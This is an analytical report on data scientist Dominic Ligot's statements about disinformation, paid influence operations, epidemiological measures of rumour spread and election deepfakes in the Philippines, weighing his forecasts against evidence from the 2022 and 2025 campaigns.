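# Dominic Ligot on disinformation, social media and elections in the Philippines

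## Who is Dominic Ligot, and what was happening in Philippine elections when he spoke?

Dominic Vincent "Doc" Ligot is a Filipino data scientist and entrepreneur. He founded the data company CirroLytix and the advocacy group Data Ethics PH, and he often comments in the Philippine press on artificial intelligence and disinformation. Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone spreads on purpose, unlike misinformation, which people pass on without that intent. Since 2024, most of his comments on elections have been about deepfakes, which are synthetic or AI-altered video, audio or images that make a person appear to say or do something they did not.

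Ligot has produced little on the subject: one technical paper, three opinion columns, and several interviews and panel appearances. Other people did the detailed research on who pays for manipulation in Philippine elections, and how much. Ligot has added a way of measuring how false claims spread, as well as warnings and proposals about AI fakes.

### His work and positions

Ligot began his career in risk analytics at banks. In *Doc Ligot on AI, Impact, and Why the Philippines Needs 1 Million AI Workers*, an interview with the business site Financial Adviser, Ligot (2025) says he changed direction during a typhoon season. His team was following reports on social media when he realised that the posts were cries for help, and that data could serve the public as well as banks. One of CirroLytix's early projects, AEDES, grew out of a hackathon and predicts dengue outbreaks from search trends,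 climate data and satellite images. In 2021, he and his co-authors applied a similar idea to rumours, treating them as infections.

Dominic Ligot held four positions in 2024, according to his byline on *Getting to the bottom of the deepfake problem*, a column for the broadcaster GMA's news site. He was founder, chief executive and chief technology officer of CirroLytix, and founder of Data Ethics PH, which he says started in 2019. He headed AI and research at IBPAP, the trade association for Philippine call centres and other outsourcing firms. He also represented the Philippines on the expert panel that advises the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned in 2023 to survey the science.

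Some of this is out of date. Data and AI Ethics PH's *About us*, the advocacy group's page under its present name, lists Claire San Juan-Tayco as chief executive of CirroLytix and Carl Javier as executive director of the group, with Ligot as founder of both. He has probably left the IBPAP post too. Global CIO Forum's *Dominic Vincent Ligot*, a recent speaker profile, omits it and calls him chair of AI ethics and safety at the Philippine AI Business Association, the same title press reports gave him in November 2025. Both pages still list him on the expert panel, but neither is dated, so it is unclear whether he still sits on it.

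MMA Global's *Dominic Ligot*, an older undated profile, lists him as a board member of the Philippine Center for Investigative Journalism, so he has some connection to the press he advises. CirroLytix sells AI training and consulting, so he earns his living from people adopting AI, and public fear of the technology doesn't obviously help that business.

### What he has said, and when

Dates matter here, because a forecast from before the May 2025 elections can be checked against them and a comment from afterwards cannot. In order, with the kind of document each one is:

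- 2021, research paper. Ligot, Brennan-Rieder and colleagues (2021), in *Infodemiology*, used tools from epidemiology to measure the spread of false claims about COVID-19. They posted it on SSRN, a repository for papers that may not have been through a journal's review. Politics comes in only as a suggestion that the same methods would work on political disinformation.
- Mid-2024, opinion column. *Getting to the bottom of the deepfake problem* sorts deepfakes into types and discusses how to police them. Ligot wrote it soon after Comelec, the Commission on Elections, which runs and regulates Philippine elections, announced that it planned to ban them.
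- 27 July 2024, press comment. A fake video had appeared to show President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. taking drugs. In ABS-CBN's *Expert warns of escalation in use of deepfakes*, Ligot expected the two political camps to retaliate against each other in kind.
- August or September 2024, interview. GMA News Online's *AI, deepfakes to figure more in campaign for Eleksyon 2025* has his fullest forecast for the midterms. The article refers to Comelec rules due before 1 October 2024, which places it in those weeks.
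- September 2024, video talk. He discussed AI in political reporting for the Hanns Seidel Foundation, a German political foundation.
- October 2024, remarks at a business forum. Go, in *Monday's AI*, a Philippine Star column of 9 October, reports him complaining that the country was "obsessed" with bad news about scams and deepfakes and could fall behind in using AI.
- Probably late 2024, opinion column. Ligot, in *How deep is your fake*, argues that a convincing fake could change the course of an election. He calls Prabowo Subianto, who became Indonesia's president in October 2024, the "then-President-elect", which suggests he was writing after that date.
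- 11 April 2025, forum of the Philippine Press Institute, a month before the vote. ABS-CBN's *Journalists urged to train on AI* reports a talk mostly about newsrooms. He told journalists to learn the tools because "bad guys" were already using them.
- 4 August 2025, interview. This is the Financial Adviser conversation about his career. He says his team has built systems that flag fake news and map disinformation networks, and he names both the misuse of AI and its overregulation as worries.
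- 2 October 2025, opinion column. Ligot (2025), in *Deepfakes*, calls for criminal penalties and takes as its main example an AI-generated video of schoolboys defending Vice President Sara Duterte. He dates the video to "early 2025". Fortune (2025) places it in June, after the midterms.
- 24 November 2025, panel remarks at a memorial lecture in Manila. The news site Rappler reported them in *24th Jaime V. Ongpin lecture focuses on fighting disinformation* (2025). Ligot argued for limiting the reach of coordinated falsehoods over policing what people say.

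Within a few weeks in 2024, he told GMA to expect an influx of election deepfakes and told a business audience that Filipinos focused too much on deepfakes. The two statements are compatible, since a real risk can still crowd out other topics, but he clearly adjusts his emphasis to his audience. His forecasts that can be checked against the midterms all date from the second half of 2024.

### The elections of 2016, 2022 and 2025

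Katie Harbath, a Facebook executive, labelled the Philippines "patient zero" of global disinformation because of its 2016 presidential election. Rodrigo Duterte won with a campaign that combined grassroots support with the country's first troll farms, according to ISEAS (2024), a research institute in Singapore. A troll farm is a group paid to run many social media accounts that pose as ordinary users. According to TimesLIVE's *Fake accounts drove praise of Duterte and now target Philippines election* (2025), observers often credit these "click armies" with helping to sweep Duterte into office. It is hard to say how much they helped, because Duterte also had a great many real supporters posting for him.

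ISEAS adds that Filipinos have relied on social media for their voting choices ever since. Facebook had 83.85 million users in the country in early 2022, which the fact-checking organisation VERA Files put at 78.6% of the population, though some of those accounts will have been fake. The Hanns Seidel Foundation notes that traditional media still matter for news in the provinces. Of 298 pieces of content that VERA Files flagged around the 2022 election, 207 were Facebook posts, and TikTok had overtaken YouTube for second place. The count may be skewed towards Facebook because VERA Files checks posts as a partner of Facebook's owner, Meta.

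Ferdinand Marcos Jr., the son of the former dictator, won the presidency in that 2022 election with about 59% of the vote. His main opponent was Leni Robredo, who had beaten him for the vice presidency in 2016. In a study that Rappler (2022) published, Gerardo Eusebio, a political marketing consultant and lecturer, reviewed its fact-checks from October 2021 to March 2022. He counted 256 claims, including 207 on Facebook, 24 on YouTube and 20 on TikTok. Nearly all the claims about Robredo attacked her, for instance by alleging that communists supported her. Those about Marcos nearly always flattered him, with stories of wealth and academic achievement, and others praised his father's rule.

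Eusebio also found that the 256 claims had drawn about 67.5 million interactions (such as likes, shares and comments), more than 15 times the figure for the 2019 midterms. That multiple is too high as a measure of election lies, because the two most popular claims were about the war in Ukraine, and the top one alone drew more than 8.7 million interactions. The sample also includes only claims that Rappler's staff chose to check.

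*The election of Marcos Jr. in the Philippines*, from MDIF, a fund that invests in independent news media, says the falsehoods had a decisive effect on the result. A count of posts can't show that, and Marcos had led the presidential polls since they began. MDIF also argues that years of networked propaganda had rehabilitated the Marcos name and prepared the ground for his victory. This explanation fits his early polling lead better, but it is even harder to test.

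Marcos won the presidency in 2022 in alliance with Sara Duterte, the former president's daughter, who became vice president. That alliance had collapsed by the midterms of May 2025, when voters elected the House of Representatives, half the Senate and local officials. In March 2025 the authorities arrested Rodrigo Duterte on a warrant from the International Criminal Court. False claims then surged, including that the court had no jurisdiction and that the arrest was a kidnapping. Cyabra, a company that analyses fake accounts, told TimesLIVE that fake profiles were being used to build sympathy for him. Sara Duterte faced an impeachment trial in which the new senators would vote. Influence Industry Project's *Influence Campaigns in the Philippines* calls this arguably the highest stake of the midterms, because a conviction would have barred her from running for president in 2028.

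When Ligot talked about deepfakes in 2024 and 2025, the Philippines had two feuding political dynasties and an industry that could already manufacture online support without AI.

### How paid manipulation works

Jonathan Corpus Ong and Jason Cabañes interviewed people in the Philippine disinformation industry for *Architects of Networked Disinformation* (2018) and found that it resembled an advertising campaign more than the popular image of a room full of trolls. Strategists from advertising and public relations lead the work, taking on a politician as a client and setting the campaign's themes. Influencers below them, many of them anonymous, turn the themes into jokes, memes and indignant posts for their existing followers. Account operators at the bottom use batches of fake profiles to like, share and comment, which makes a message look popular before it is.

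In Carnegie Council's *Fake News in the Philippines, with Jonathan Corpus Ong* (2018), Ong described the strategists as upper-middle-class professionals with long experience of selling soft drinks and shampoo. Politics was "just a change of clients", usually a sideline to their day jobs, and people in the industry knew who they were. Company managers with ties to politicians introduced Ong and Cabañes to the staff below them. This gave the two researchers access few outsiders get, but it also means they met the people the managers were willing to introduce.

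The lowest tier is the easiest to see. The South China Morning Post describes commenters whose profiles contain little beyond generic religious or pro-government messages, and reports that candidates and officials routinely pay for such accounts to smear opponents and promote themselves. Removing these accounts doesn't stop the strategist from ordering more.

Much of what the strategists commission isn't false. Researchers therefore use the term "influence operations" for organised, often hidden efforts to shape public opinion, whether the content is true, false or slanted. A candidate who secretly pays a popular TikTok creator to post genuine clips of a rally is running an influence operation without disinformation, and a fact-checker has nothing to flag. After studying the 2025 midterms, the Sigla Research Center concluded that disinformation itself was now more about "emotional control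 and identity politics" than facts and lies, Cabilis reported for the news site PressOne.ph. That definition would cover most influence operations, so it is clearer to keep the two terms separate.

The best-known estimate of spending on covert campaigning by influencers is in *Political Economy of Covert Influence Operations in the 2022 Philippine Elections* (2023), from Internews, a non-profit that supports independent media. It puts the 2022 total at 600 million to 1.5 billion pesos, or roughly US$11 million to US$27 million.

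The researchers had no invoices to add up, so they estimated the figure in stages. They first used computational analysis of several indicators across social media to look for influencers whose behaviour suggested hidden political work. They then assumed what these influencers charge and applied two payment models. In a pay-per-post model, an influencer's cost is the rate per post multiplied by the number of political posts. In a retainer model, the client pays a set fee for a period, however much the influencer publishes.

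Errors in the earlier stages carry through to both models. If the assumed rates are twice the real ones, the total doubles. Counting unpaid fans who behave like paid workers raises the estimate, while missing discreet professionals whom the indicators don't detect lowers it. The top of the range is two and a half times the bottom, so the estimate is best read as an order of magnitude.

Even the low end is large compared with what candidates spend openly. Camille Villar, one of the highest spenders on Facebook advertising, paid 25 million pesos for it in the last three months before the 2025 midterms, according to the Influence Industry Project. The comparison is rough because she is one candidate in a different election. Meta's transparency tools record her advertisements, but a private payment to an influencer leaves no public trace except patterns in the posts, which someone has to look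 for.

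## How did his team measure the spread of false claims on social media?

Ligot has twice helped build methods for finding such patterns. In 2019 he and two friends mapped the links between fake news websites, and in 2021 he and four co-authors treated false claims about COVID-19 as an epidemic. Neither project dealt with an election. Ligot, CirroLytix and Data Ethics PH appear to have published no election dataset or study of political posts, although an undated profile, *Dominic “Doc” Ligot*, lists "fighting disinformation infodemics" among his current work. An infodemic is a rapid, epidemic-like spread of information, much of it false.

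In 2019, Ligot, the game developer Carlos Nazareno and the engineer Nikko Torcita built Troglodyte for a Manila hackathon. The database linked websites that had the same owner, host or webmaster. According to Good News Pilipinas' *UP, Ateneo, La Salle alumni trio wins Break the Fake Grand Hackathon*, Nazareno had counted about 60 international and 90 Filipino fake news sites. Ligot reasoned that if one such site is connected to five others, those five are probably compromised too. This inference is fair when the sites share an owner but weak when they share a host, because a single hosting company can serve thousands of unrelated sites. Roderos (2019), in *Visual mapping of disinformation in the web wins international hackathon*, quotes the team as saying that "tech alone is not a solution" and that people had to work alongside machines.

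The 2021 paper examined how fast a claim travels and who passes it on, neither of which a map of websites shows.

### The reproduction number

Ligot and colleagues borrowed their main measure, the reproduction number (Rt), from epidemiology. It is the average number of new cases that each current case produces at time t. The spread grows when Rt is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. For a rumour, the natural equivalent of a case is a post that repeats it.

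Small differences in Rt compound quickly. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 100 posts carry a false claim. At an Rt of 4, they lead to 400 posts in the first generation, 1,600 in the second and 6,400 in the third. At an Rt of 1.5, they lead to 150, 225 and about 338.

Nobody can observe Rt directly, because few posts record which earlier post prompted them. Epidemiologists often estimate it by dividing today's new cases by a weighted sum of recent ones:

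Rt = I(t) / [w(1)·I(t−1) + w(2)·I(t−2) + …]

Here I(t) is the number of new cases on day t, and w(s) is the share of infections that people pass on s days after catching the disease. For a disease, researchers get these weights by tracing who infected whom. Posts have no fixed infectious period, because someone may repeat a rumour within a minute or three years later.

The estimate of Rt depends on the interval between seeing a rumour and repeating it. If posts about a rumour double every day and people typically repeat it one day after seeing it, Rt is 2. If the typical delay is two days, the same posts give an Rt of 4, and if it is half a day, about 1.4. The abstract of the 2021 paper doesn't specify the estimator, the interval, or the platform or country the posts came from, so its Rt values are hard to compare with those from other studies.

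The figures are easier to compare with each other. Ligot and colleagues found that one topic, which the abstract doesn't name, peaked at 4 to 5, compared with 1 to 3 for misinformation in general. If they used the same interval throughout, the unnamed topic was growing faster at its peak. Some of the gap may still come from averaging, because the general figure pools many topics that peak on different days, which flattens its curve. A single small topic can jump when a few accounts post at once.

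Other teams' results show how unstable such estimates can be. *The COVID-19 Social Media Infodemic* (2020) modelled the growth in the number of people posting about the virus on several platforms and estimated R0, the reproduction number at the start of an outbreak. For Instagram, a standard model that sorts people into susceptible, infected and recovered produced an R0 of around 100, which the researchers called unrealistic. In *Analysis and Insights for Myths Circulating on Twitter During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, the estimate for the miscellaneous category of myths was 25.594 because of a burst of tweets just before data collection ended, when many newly "infected" users had not yet had time to "recover".

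Rt doesn't separate true claims from false ones either, so someone has to decide which claims are false before calculating it. The published version of *The COVID-19 social media infodemic* found no difference in how information from reliable and questionable sources spread.

### Topics and networks

The second method, topic modelling, sorts a large set of posts by subject. The software finds clusters of words that tend to occur together in unlabelled posts. "Garlic", "ginger" and "boil" might form one cluster. The software treats each cluster as a topic and each post as a mixture of topics, and a person then reads the clusters and names them. Ligot and colleagues found 42 topics, and drew word clouds for them and a heat map of how similar they were to each other. A map like this could help a health agency, since one rebuttal may work for two rumours that share most of their vocabulary. In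 most topic models the analyst sets or tunes the number of topics, so 42 is not a count of separate rumours.

Posts in Filipino are hard to sort automatically. In *Interdisciplinary Approach to Identify and Characterize COVID-19 Misinformation on Twitter*, Catapang (2023) reports that a research team tried it on 12,631 tweets from the Manila region. They trained software on 506 tweets that people had labelled as misinformation, and it flagged 165 more. Health experts read all 165 and found that 115 (69.7%) contained no misinformation. The team thought this was probably because many users wrote in Filipino or mixed it with English. The tweets dated from early 2020, and current language models would probably do much better, but a study from 2021 had tools closer to Catapang's than to today's.

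The third method is to draw networks. Ligot and colleagues used directed and undirected graphs to look for super-spreaders and for "multiple carriers", communities that circulate several false claims. In a directed graph, arrows can show a claim passing from one account or group to another, so a point with many outgoing arrows is a likely super-spreader. An undirected graph has plain lines, which can join communities that carried the same claim.

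Their sample of misinformation posts produced a network of 385 groups and 804 connections. If each connection joins two groups, each group had about four on average. The largest group had 1,643 shares and 1,063,579 interactions over 12 months, or roughly 650 per share. The terms "groups", "shares" and "interactions" suggest that the posts were on Facebook.

A million interactions is a lot of attention, but it doesn't mean a million people believed the claims, since some people comment to argue or share to mock. When Catapang's team read tweets by hand, they classed 77 of the 398 that contained misinformation as satire or parody, including one whose writer told the virus to stay away because she still didn't have a boyfriend.

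### Would it work on political disinformation?

Ligot and colleagues suggested that it would, but they gave no political results in the abstract.

Camargo and Simon (2021) reject the comparison with disease altogether in *Are We Really Living in an ‘Infodemic’?* They point out that an epidemic has one traceable cause, while many people with different motives start and alter a story. People also choose what to read, believe and pass on, and much information reaches them by broadcast rather than from person to person. The Skeptic's *Comparing misinformation to a virus is both accurate and useful* defends the models because they let researchers simulate how a claim spreads and test interventions such as moderation.

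A model can be useful even if beliefs don't behave like germs. The objection about broadcasting is more serious because it affects Rt itself. If a television host repeats a rumour and 10,000 viewers post about it that evening, Rt rises sharply even though none of those posts caused another.

Paid campaigns create the same illusion on purpose. If a strategist orders 100 posts on Monday, 400 on Tuesday and 1,600 on Wednesday, the formula gives an Rt of 4 with an interval of one day. On a chart, this would look like a rumour spreading quickly through the public, even if only paid accounts had posted it. Epidemiologists have a similar problem when travellers bring in a disease, so they count imported cases separately. Doing the same with posts requires knowing which accounts are paid.

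Data from a single platform can also mislead. In *Covid-19 infodemic reveals new tipping point epidemiology and a revised R formula*, Johnson, Velásquez and colleagues (2020) found that online communities form temporary links, within and across platforms, about as quickly as the content spreads. A claim that is dying out in one place can revive in another, so an Rt below 1 on Facebook would be weak evidence that the claim is dying out overall.

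Elections also differ from health emergencies in their timing. In a pandemic, people urgently want answers that nobody has yet, so rumours spread instead. In May 2025 Cinelli and Gesualdo, in *Infodemic Versus Viral Information Spread*, grouped elections with other scheduled events whose online traffic is more predictable, and left open whether infodemics occur outside health. This predictability partly helps campaign monitors, who know when the surge will come and can prepare rebuttals to old stories.

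Network analysis transfers to politics better than Rt does. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) linked accounts that left suspiciously similar traces, such as the same images, hashtag sequences or posting times. It found coordinated groups of Twitter accounts in all five case studies, which included US elections and the Hong Kong protests.

This evidence can't show whether the coordination is dishonest. Activists coordinate openly, and one person with a single fake account deceives people without coordinating with anyone. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) notes that researchers have had only limited success in telling authentic from inauthentic coordination. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) points out that fans who share the same meme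 can also look organised. Rodrigo Duterte's hired accounts would be hard to tell apart from his many sincere supporters on this evidence.

Close reading of the accounts can sometimes distinguish one operation from another. *Two coordinated networks, one domestic, one foreign* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's digital forensics lab, DFRLab, describes two sets of fake profiles that left formulaic comments and AI-generated images under posts by the same left-wing Philippine groups and activists. One operation was domestic and aligned with the state, and the other was foreign. A reproduction number calculated from those comments would have combined the two operations into one outbreak.

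### Counting falsehoods or studying operations

All three of the 2021 methods start from a collection of false claims, but the 2022 campaigns often didn't use any. Ong, Fallorina and colleagues (2022), in *Parallel Public Spheres*, concluded that the tactics of that election went beyond disinformation and escaped fact-checking. They described influence operations as "neither illegal nor deceitful", but said these operations exploited gaps in campaign finance rules, platform policies and journalistic norms. The description is generous about deceit, since many influencers seem to have taken secret payments.

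A dataset of misinformation would miss videos like the comic series by Senator Imee Marcos, the president's sister. She and her influencer friends made fun of a character called Len-Len, an obvious stand-in for Leni Robredo. In *Chasing the Wind?*, Lanuza, Sanchez and Berizo (2026) say the sketches didn't necessarily contain lies. They alluded to stories about Robredo that others had been planting since 2016, and viewers filled in the rest.

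Ong and colleagues also argue that the Marcos campaign benefited from historical distortions planted long before. A method that looks for peaks can miss these. If people repeat a flattering myth about martial law at a steady rate for ten years, its Rt stays at about 1 and it never stands out on a chart, though it may do more to change minds than a rumour that flares up for a week.

In a University of the Philippines discussion paper, Lanuza and colleagues argue that the field relies too much on counting. They cite a review of 1,041 journal articles in which 84.1% used computational methods, experiments, surveys or quantitative content analysis. They think researchers end up studying whatever platforms allow them to count. Funding encourages this too, according to a Philippine participant in another 2026 study, quoted in Daily Guardian's *Funders keep missing disinformation’s real battleground*: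 "Funders are obsessed with tools that are scalable."

Their alternative is connective ethnography, or following the same stories and people both online and in person. From October 2024 to March 2025 their team did this in several places, including Cebu City and Laoag, the Marcos family's home base. In Laoag they found Meta's public ad archive of little use, because most sponsored posts ran through personal or entertainment accounts that nobody had registered as political. Payment came in cash, favours or digital gifts, so the researchers asked local media workers for the going rates.

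In Cebu, people offline discussed flooding, traffic and food prices rather than the most prominent stories in online groups. Some voters in the mountains relied more on local leaders' endorsements than on any campaign. Ranking topics by their online growth would have been a poor guide to what mattered to voters there.

Fieldwork also has weaknesses. Research in two cities can't establish how common a practice is nationally, and the findings depend heavily on who agrees to talk. The 2026 paper isn't independent support for Ong's, since Lanuza and Sanchez co-wrote both. They accept that quantitative work is good for estimating the scale of an operation and testing whether a remedy works, and Lanuza also worked on the Internews estimate of covert influencer spending.

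The best argument for measurement is that there are far more posts than any field team could read. An analysis of the 2022 campaign that Rappler published used 2,162,463 Facebook posts and traced election propaganda through pages that looked non-political. Burgos (2022), in *Marcos content spreads via super-sharers on Facebook*, identified the pages that did most to amplify posts about the Marcos family. The page of Larry Gadon, a lawyer allied with them, led the list in late 2021. Journalists at ABS-CBN did this analysis, which is similar to the search for super-spreaders that Ligot and colleagues had proposed.

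Rt can also help fact-checkers choose what to work on. A plain tally can't, because it describes only what has already spread. VERA Files, for example, analysed 685 fact checks published up to the end of April 2022 and could report which candidates the falsehoods targeted most. Suppose one rumour has 10,000 current posts and an Rt of 0.8, and another has 200 posts and an Rt of 3. By the third generation, the first has fallen to 5,120 posts and the second has risen to 5,400. A fact-checker with time for only one should probably choose the second, even if both Rt figures are rough.

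The two approaches work best together. In Laoag, Lanuza and colleagues used online monitoring to decide whom to interview and what to ask, then checked the posts against what people told them. Online monitoring has become harder since Meta shut down CrowdTangle, the tool from which Rappler got its two million posts.

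## What did he expect deepfakes to do to elections, and did it happen in 2025?

Ligot's 2021 work on rumours dealt with how false claims travel. His election forecasts, from 2024, deal with how easily someone can now fabricate evidence and what voters do when they see it. He never set out the whole argument in one place, but his statements from that year form a chain:

- Anyone can make a deepfake. Ligot told GMA News Online that apps for generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video from patterns learned in data, were "now all hosted online". A subscriber could make a fake "on the fly" for very little money, so he expected an influx of them for the elections.
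- Fakes are getting harder to spot. He said in the same interview that it was increasingly difficult to tell, then corrected himself: "you won't know it's fake anymore".
- People trust their eyes. In *How deep is your fake*, Ligot argued that people believe visual information more readily than text and that it influences them more.
- A fake can therefore ruin a candidate and swing an election. He imagined a video of a politician making racist remarks or accepting a bribe.
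- Eventually people stop believing real footage too. "No one will trust any photo and video anymore," he told GMA.

Researchers use the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit dishonest people get when the public, knowing that fakes exist, doubts authentic evidence. For example, a mayor filmed taking a bribe can claim that the video is AI-generated.

Ligot said he had seen the potential for campaign deepfakes since 2018, but he told GMA that he had seen no "serious use" of them concerning the upcoming elections. Political deepfakes already existed by then. South China Morning Post's *‘Audio deepfake’ of Marcos Jnr ordering military action against China* reports that in April 2024 the president's office debunked a clip that imitated his voice over a slideshow of Chinese ships. The fake drug video followed in July. Marcos wasn't a candidate in the midterms, so Ligot's remark is defensible if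 he meant it narrowly.

He had taken the drug video more seriously. When he predicted retaliation, he told ABS-CBN that Duterte's supporters had "fired the first shot". The article also appears to quote him comparing the video with a supposed sex tape of Leila de Lima, a senator whom House leaders targeted in 2016, and calling that episode "even worse". The comparison is awkward for a warning about AI, because the House leaders only had to say they had seen a tape.

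Many people made similar forecasts. Caling (2024), in *Deepfakes, AI-generated disinfo threaten 2025 polls, veteran journos warn*, reports that journalists at a University of the Philippines conference in June 2024 expected AI to make disinformation much worse in the midterms. If Ligot's forecast came true, that would be little evidence that he had unusual foresight.

He also expected AI to be used in everything from speeches to advertisements because it saves time, and he thought producing content faster was "generally" a good thing. Fact-checkers don't record speeches that a candidate's staff drafted with a chatbot, so their counts can't show whether this part of the forecast came true.

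### How deepfakes are made

In his mid-2024 column for GMA News Online, Ligot described three kinds of deepfake. A face swap replaces a person's face in an existing video with someone else's. The software typically learns from many pictures of both people to separate expression and pose from identity, then draws the new face with the original person's expressions. Lip-synching redraws a person's mouth in existing footage to match a different soundtrack. An AI-generated avatar is a synthetic person the software creates from scratch.

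Ligot told GMA that earlier deepfakes came from generative adversarial networks. These pair a model that produces images with one that classifies them as real or fake, and each improves by competing with the other. Many newer tools use diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step to produce an image that fits the user's description. Ligot calls detection an arms race, and the adversarial design helps explain this because developers can train a generator against any detector they can obtain.

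His three types leave out cloned voices, although he mentions synthetic audio in the interview. The omission matters because someone can fake a person's voice without faking their face, as in the April 2024 clip of Marcos.

The Philippine government's technology department uses a broader definition, under which splicing existing photos, video or audio can also produce a deepfake. That would include many shallowfakes (also called cheapfakes), which are deceptive edits made without AI, such as a cut, a false caption or a spliced clip. A count of deepfakes that doesn't separate the two will include tricks that are decades old.

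### Do convincing videos change votes?

Ligot supports his claim about visual persuasion with unnamed studies and two examples from real campaigns. Neither example involves a deepfake that fooled voters.

One is Prabowo Subianto's 2024 campaign in Indonesia, which openly used TikTok and AI-generated art to reach young people. Its best-known images were cartoons of Prabowo that nobody could have mistaken for footage. He also had less open support. *Midterm Outlooks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that online promoters known as "buzzers" aided his rise, on the model of Philippine troll armies. The political party Golkar did make a true deepfake that year, according to Fortune, which showed the former president Suharto endorsing its candidate. Suharto had died in 2008, so few viewers can have taken it for a real endorsement.

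His other example is Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that harvested the data of millions of Facebook users without their consent and used it to target advertisements. Ligot wrote in 2024 that this played "a significant role in influencing voter behavior" in the 2016 US election. Researchers dispute that, because nobody has separated the effect of those advertisements from everything else that influenced voters that year. In October 2025 he wrote, a little more cautiously, that the case underscored how data misuse "could sway" voters. The example is about targeted advertisements, which need not contain anything fake.

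Experiments give better evidence, and they support about half of his claim. In *The (Minimal) Persuasive Advantage of Political Video over Text* (2021), Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues tested political messages on 7,609 Americans. For each message, they randomly assigned participants to get a short video, a written transcript, or neither. People were more likely to believe that an event had happened if they saw it on video than if they read a transcript. Video had a much smaller advantage in changing people's attitudes and what they intended to do.

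So a fake video of a bribe might convince many voters that the bribe took place without changing how most of them vote. The study is a limited guide to Philippine elections because it tested Americans in a survey and couldn't measure the effect of seeing the same accusation every day for three months.

### The 2025 campaign

Most of the altered material that fact-checkers found in the midterms consisted of shallowfakes, which can be made without AI. Gonzales and Chua (2025), in *AI fakery rises, but cheapfakes still rule the race*, reviewed 35 altered claims that members of Tsek.ph, a Philippine fact-checking coalition, had identified from 11 February to 10 May, two days before the vote. Eleven (31%) likely used deepfakes, and the other 24 were shallowfakes.

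Some of the deepfakes were close to what Ligot had predicted. One showed Liza Araneta-Marcos, the president's wife, dancing in a campaign video for Duterte's Senate candidates. Its maker used a photo she had posted of herself in Rome with a handbag. Others linked left-wing candidates to communist rebels, including one that showed a congresswoman and a lawyer carrying weapons. Another invented a feud between Marcos and Elon Musk over a cryptocurrency platform, and one used an avatar to endorse Apollo Quiboloy, a detained preacher running for the Senate. Ten of the 11 deepfakes had manipulated audio and nine had manipulated video, so sound was at least as important as the faces in Ligot's typology.

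The shallowfakes were often just as pointed. The television host Vice Ganda recorded an endorsement of one Senate candidate, Benhur Abalos, and people re-edited it into endorsements of 12 others. Someone also doctored an image so that Vico Sotto, the mayor of Pasig City, seemed to back his own opponent. Such an image takes a few minutes to make, and a voter who believes it is as misled as one who believes a deepfake with the same message.

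The researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan found something similar in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), which drew on cases from around the world. Half of the deepfakes were not meant to deceive, and people could have made most of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI.

Ligot gave no number, so it is hard to say whether 11 deepfakes amount to the "influx" he expected. The count covers only distinct claims that fact-checkers chose to examine, and it doesn't show how many people saw each one or changed their vote because of it. Some of the 11 may have been scams with no political purpose, since Gonzales and Chua include fakes of newsreaders and tycoons promoting investments and products. The count would also miss any deepfake good enough to fool the fact-checkers. But deepfakes were a fashionable subject, and fact-checkers may have looked harder for them than for old photos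 with false captions.

His prediction of tit-for-tat attacks loosely fits the cases. Deepfakes depicted figures from both the Marcos and Duterte camps, but nobody can tell whether one side was retaliating against the other without knowing who made the deepfakes.

### Fake accounts

On 11 April 2025, Reuters reported high rates of fake accounts in discussions on X of Rodrigo Duterte's arrest and the Philippine elections. Interaksyon carried the full story as *Fake accounts drove praise of Duterte and now target Philippine election* (2025). The Israeli company Cyabra examined 1,890 profiles that had discussed the arrest and classed about a third as fake. It also classed as fake 37% of 2,154 profiles discussing the elections and about 45% of 3,033 profiles discussing a coalition that the Marcos administration backed. Cyabra says the usual range for polarising topics is 7% to 10%.

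People could have typed everything these accounts posted, so the finding neither confirms nor refutes a forecast about deepfakes. It fits better with the paid manipulation that had existed in the Philippines since 2016.

The fake accounts in the Duterte sample also attracted little attention. They made up a third of the accounts and wrote more than 1,300 of about 5,500 posts, or roughly a quarter. Their posts drew about 7,000 likes, comments and shares, or about five each. Cyabra's figure of 11.8 million views is potential reach, an estimate of how many times people might have seen the posts.

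Other reasons for caution are that Cyabra sells tools for detecting fake accounts, its software classifies the accounts, and the company did not trace who ran them. X is also a poor stand-in for Facebook.

After the vote, Cyabra's *Fake Profiles Swarmed Philippines Elections* claimed that the manufactured support had "a real impact" on the result, but offered no voting data. It notes that Duterte won the race for mayor of Davao City from detention in The Hague. He had run that city for more than two decades before he became president, so bots are hardly needed to explain his victory there.

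### The schoolboys who didn't exist

The best-known AI videos of 2025 came after the midterms. In June, allies of Sara Duterte shared an AI-generated clip of two schoolboys calling her impeachment trial "politically motivated" and an example of "selective" justice. Claire Castro, the presidential palace's press officer, attacked the politicians who had shared it for spreading fake news.

Duterte told reporters that sharing an AI video was fine as long as nobody made a profit, Fortune reports. Senator Ronald dela Rosa, an ally who had posted the video, said, "Even if it's AI…I agree with the point." Another viral video showed an AI-generated old woman supporting the impeachment. Its creator, Bernard Senocip, said that avatars let people express opinions without attracting criticism themselves.

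Ligot's chain requires the voter to mistake a fabrication for a real event, but Dela Rosa's defence works even for viewers who know the boys are AI-generated. For them, the clip is more like a political cartoon that expresses something they already think, so exposing it as AI does very little to reduce its appeal.

Deception may still have played a part. Anyone who took the boys for real students would have received false evidence that young people opposed the trial. The maker of the clip said its opinions came from real students, but viewers had no way to check. An avatar with a face and a voice can create an impression of popular support, as troll farms do with fake profiles. Dela Rosa's remark is weak evidence about his audience, since he had been caught out and had a reason to say it didn't matter.

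In his October 2025 column, Ligot treated the episode as proof that the risks were "no longer hypothetical" and said it showed how easily deepfakes could "tilt political outcomes", but he gave no evidence that this one did. Beltran writes in *Disinformation and AI-generated content drive growing partisan divide in the Philippines* that the videos went viral days after the Senate sent the case back to the House on 10 June, so they can't have caused that decision. The boys count as a deepfake under Ligot's typology, which includes avatars, but they impersonated nobody, whereas in 2024 he had warned about a fake that destroys a real candidate.

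His colleague Carl Javier drew a different lesson in Al Jazeera's *AI and disinformation fuel political tensions in the Philippines*: "This is a problem of human behaviour, not AI." He described it as a problem of influence operations that unethical use of AI made worse.

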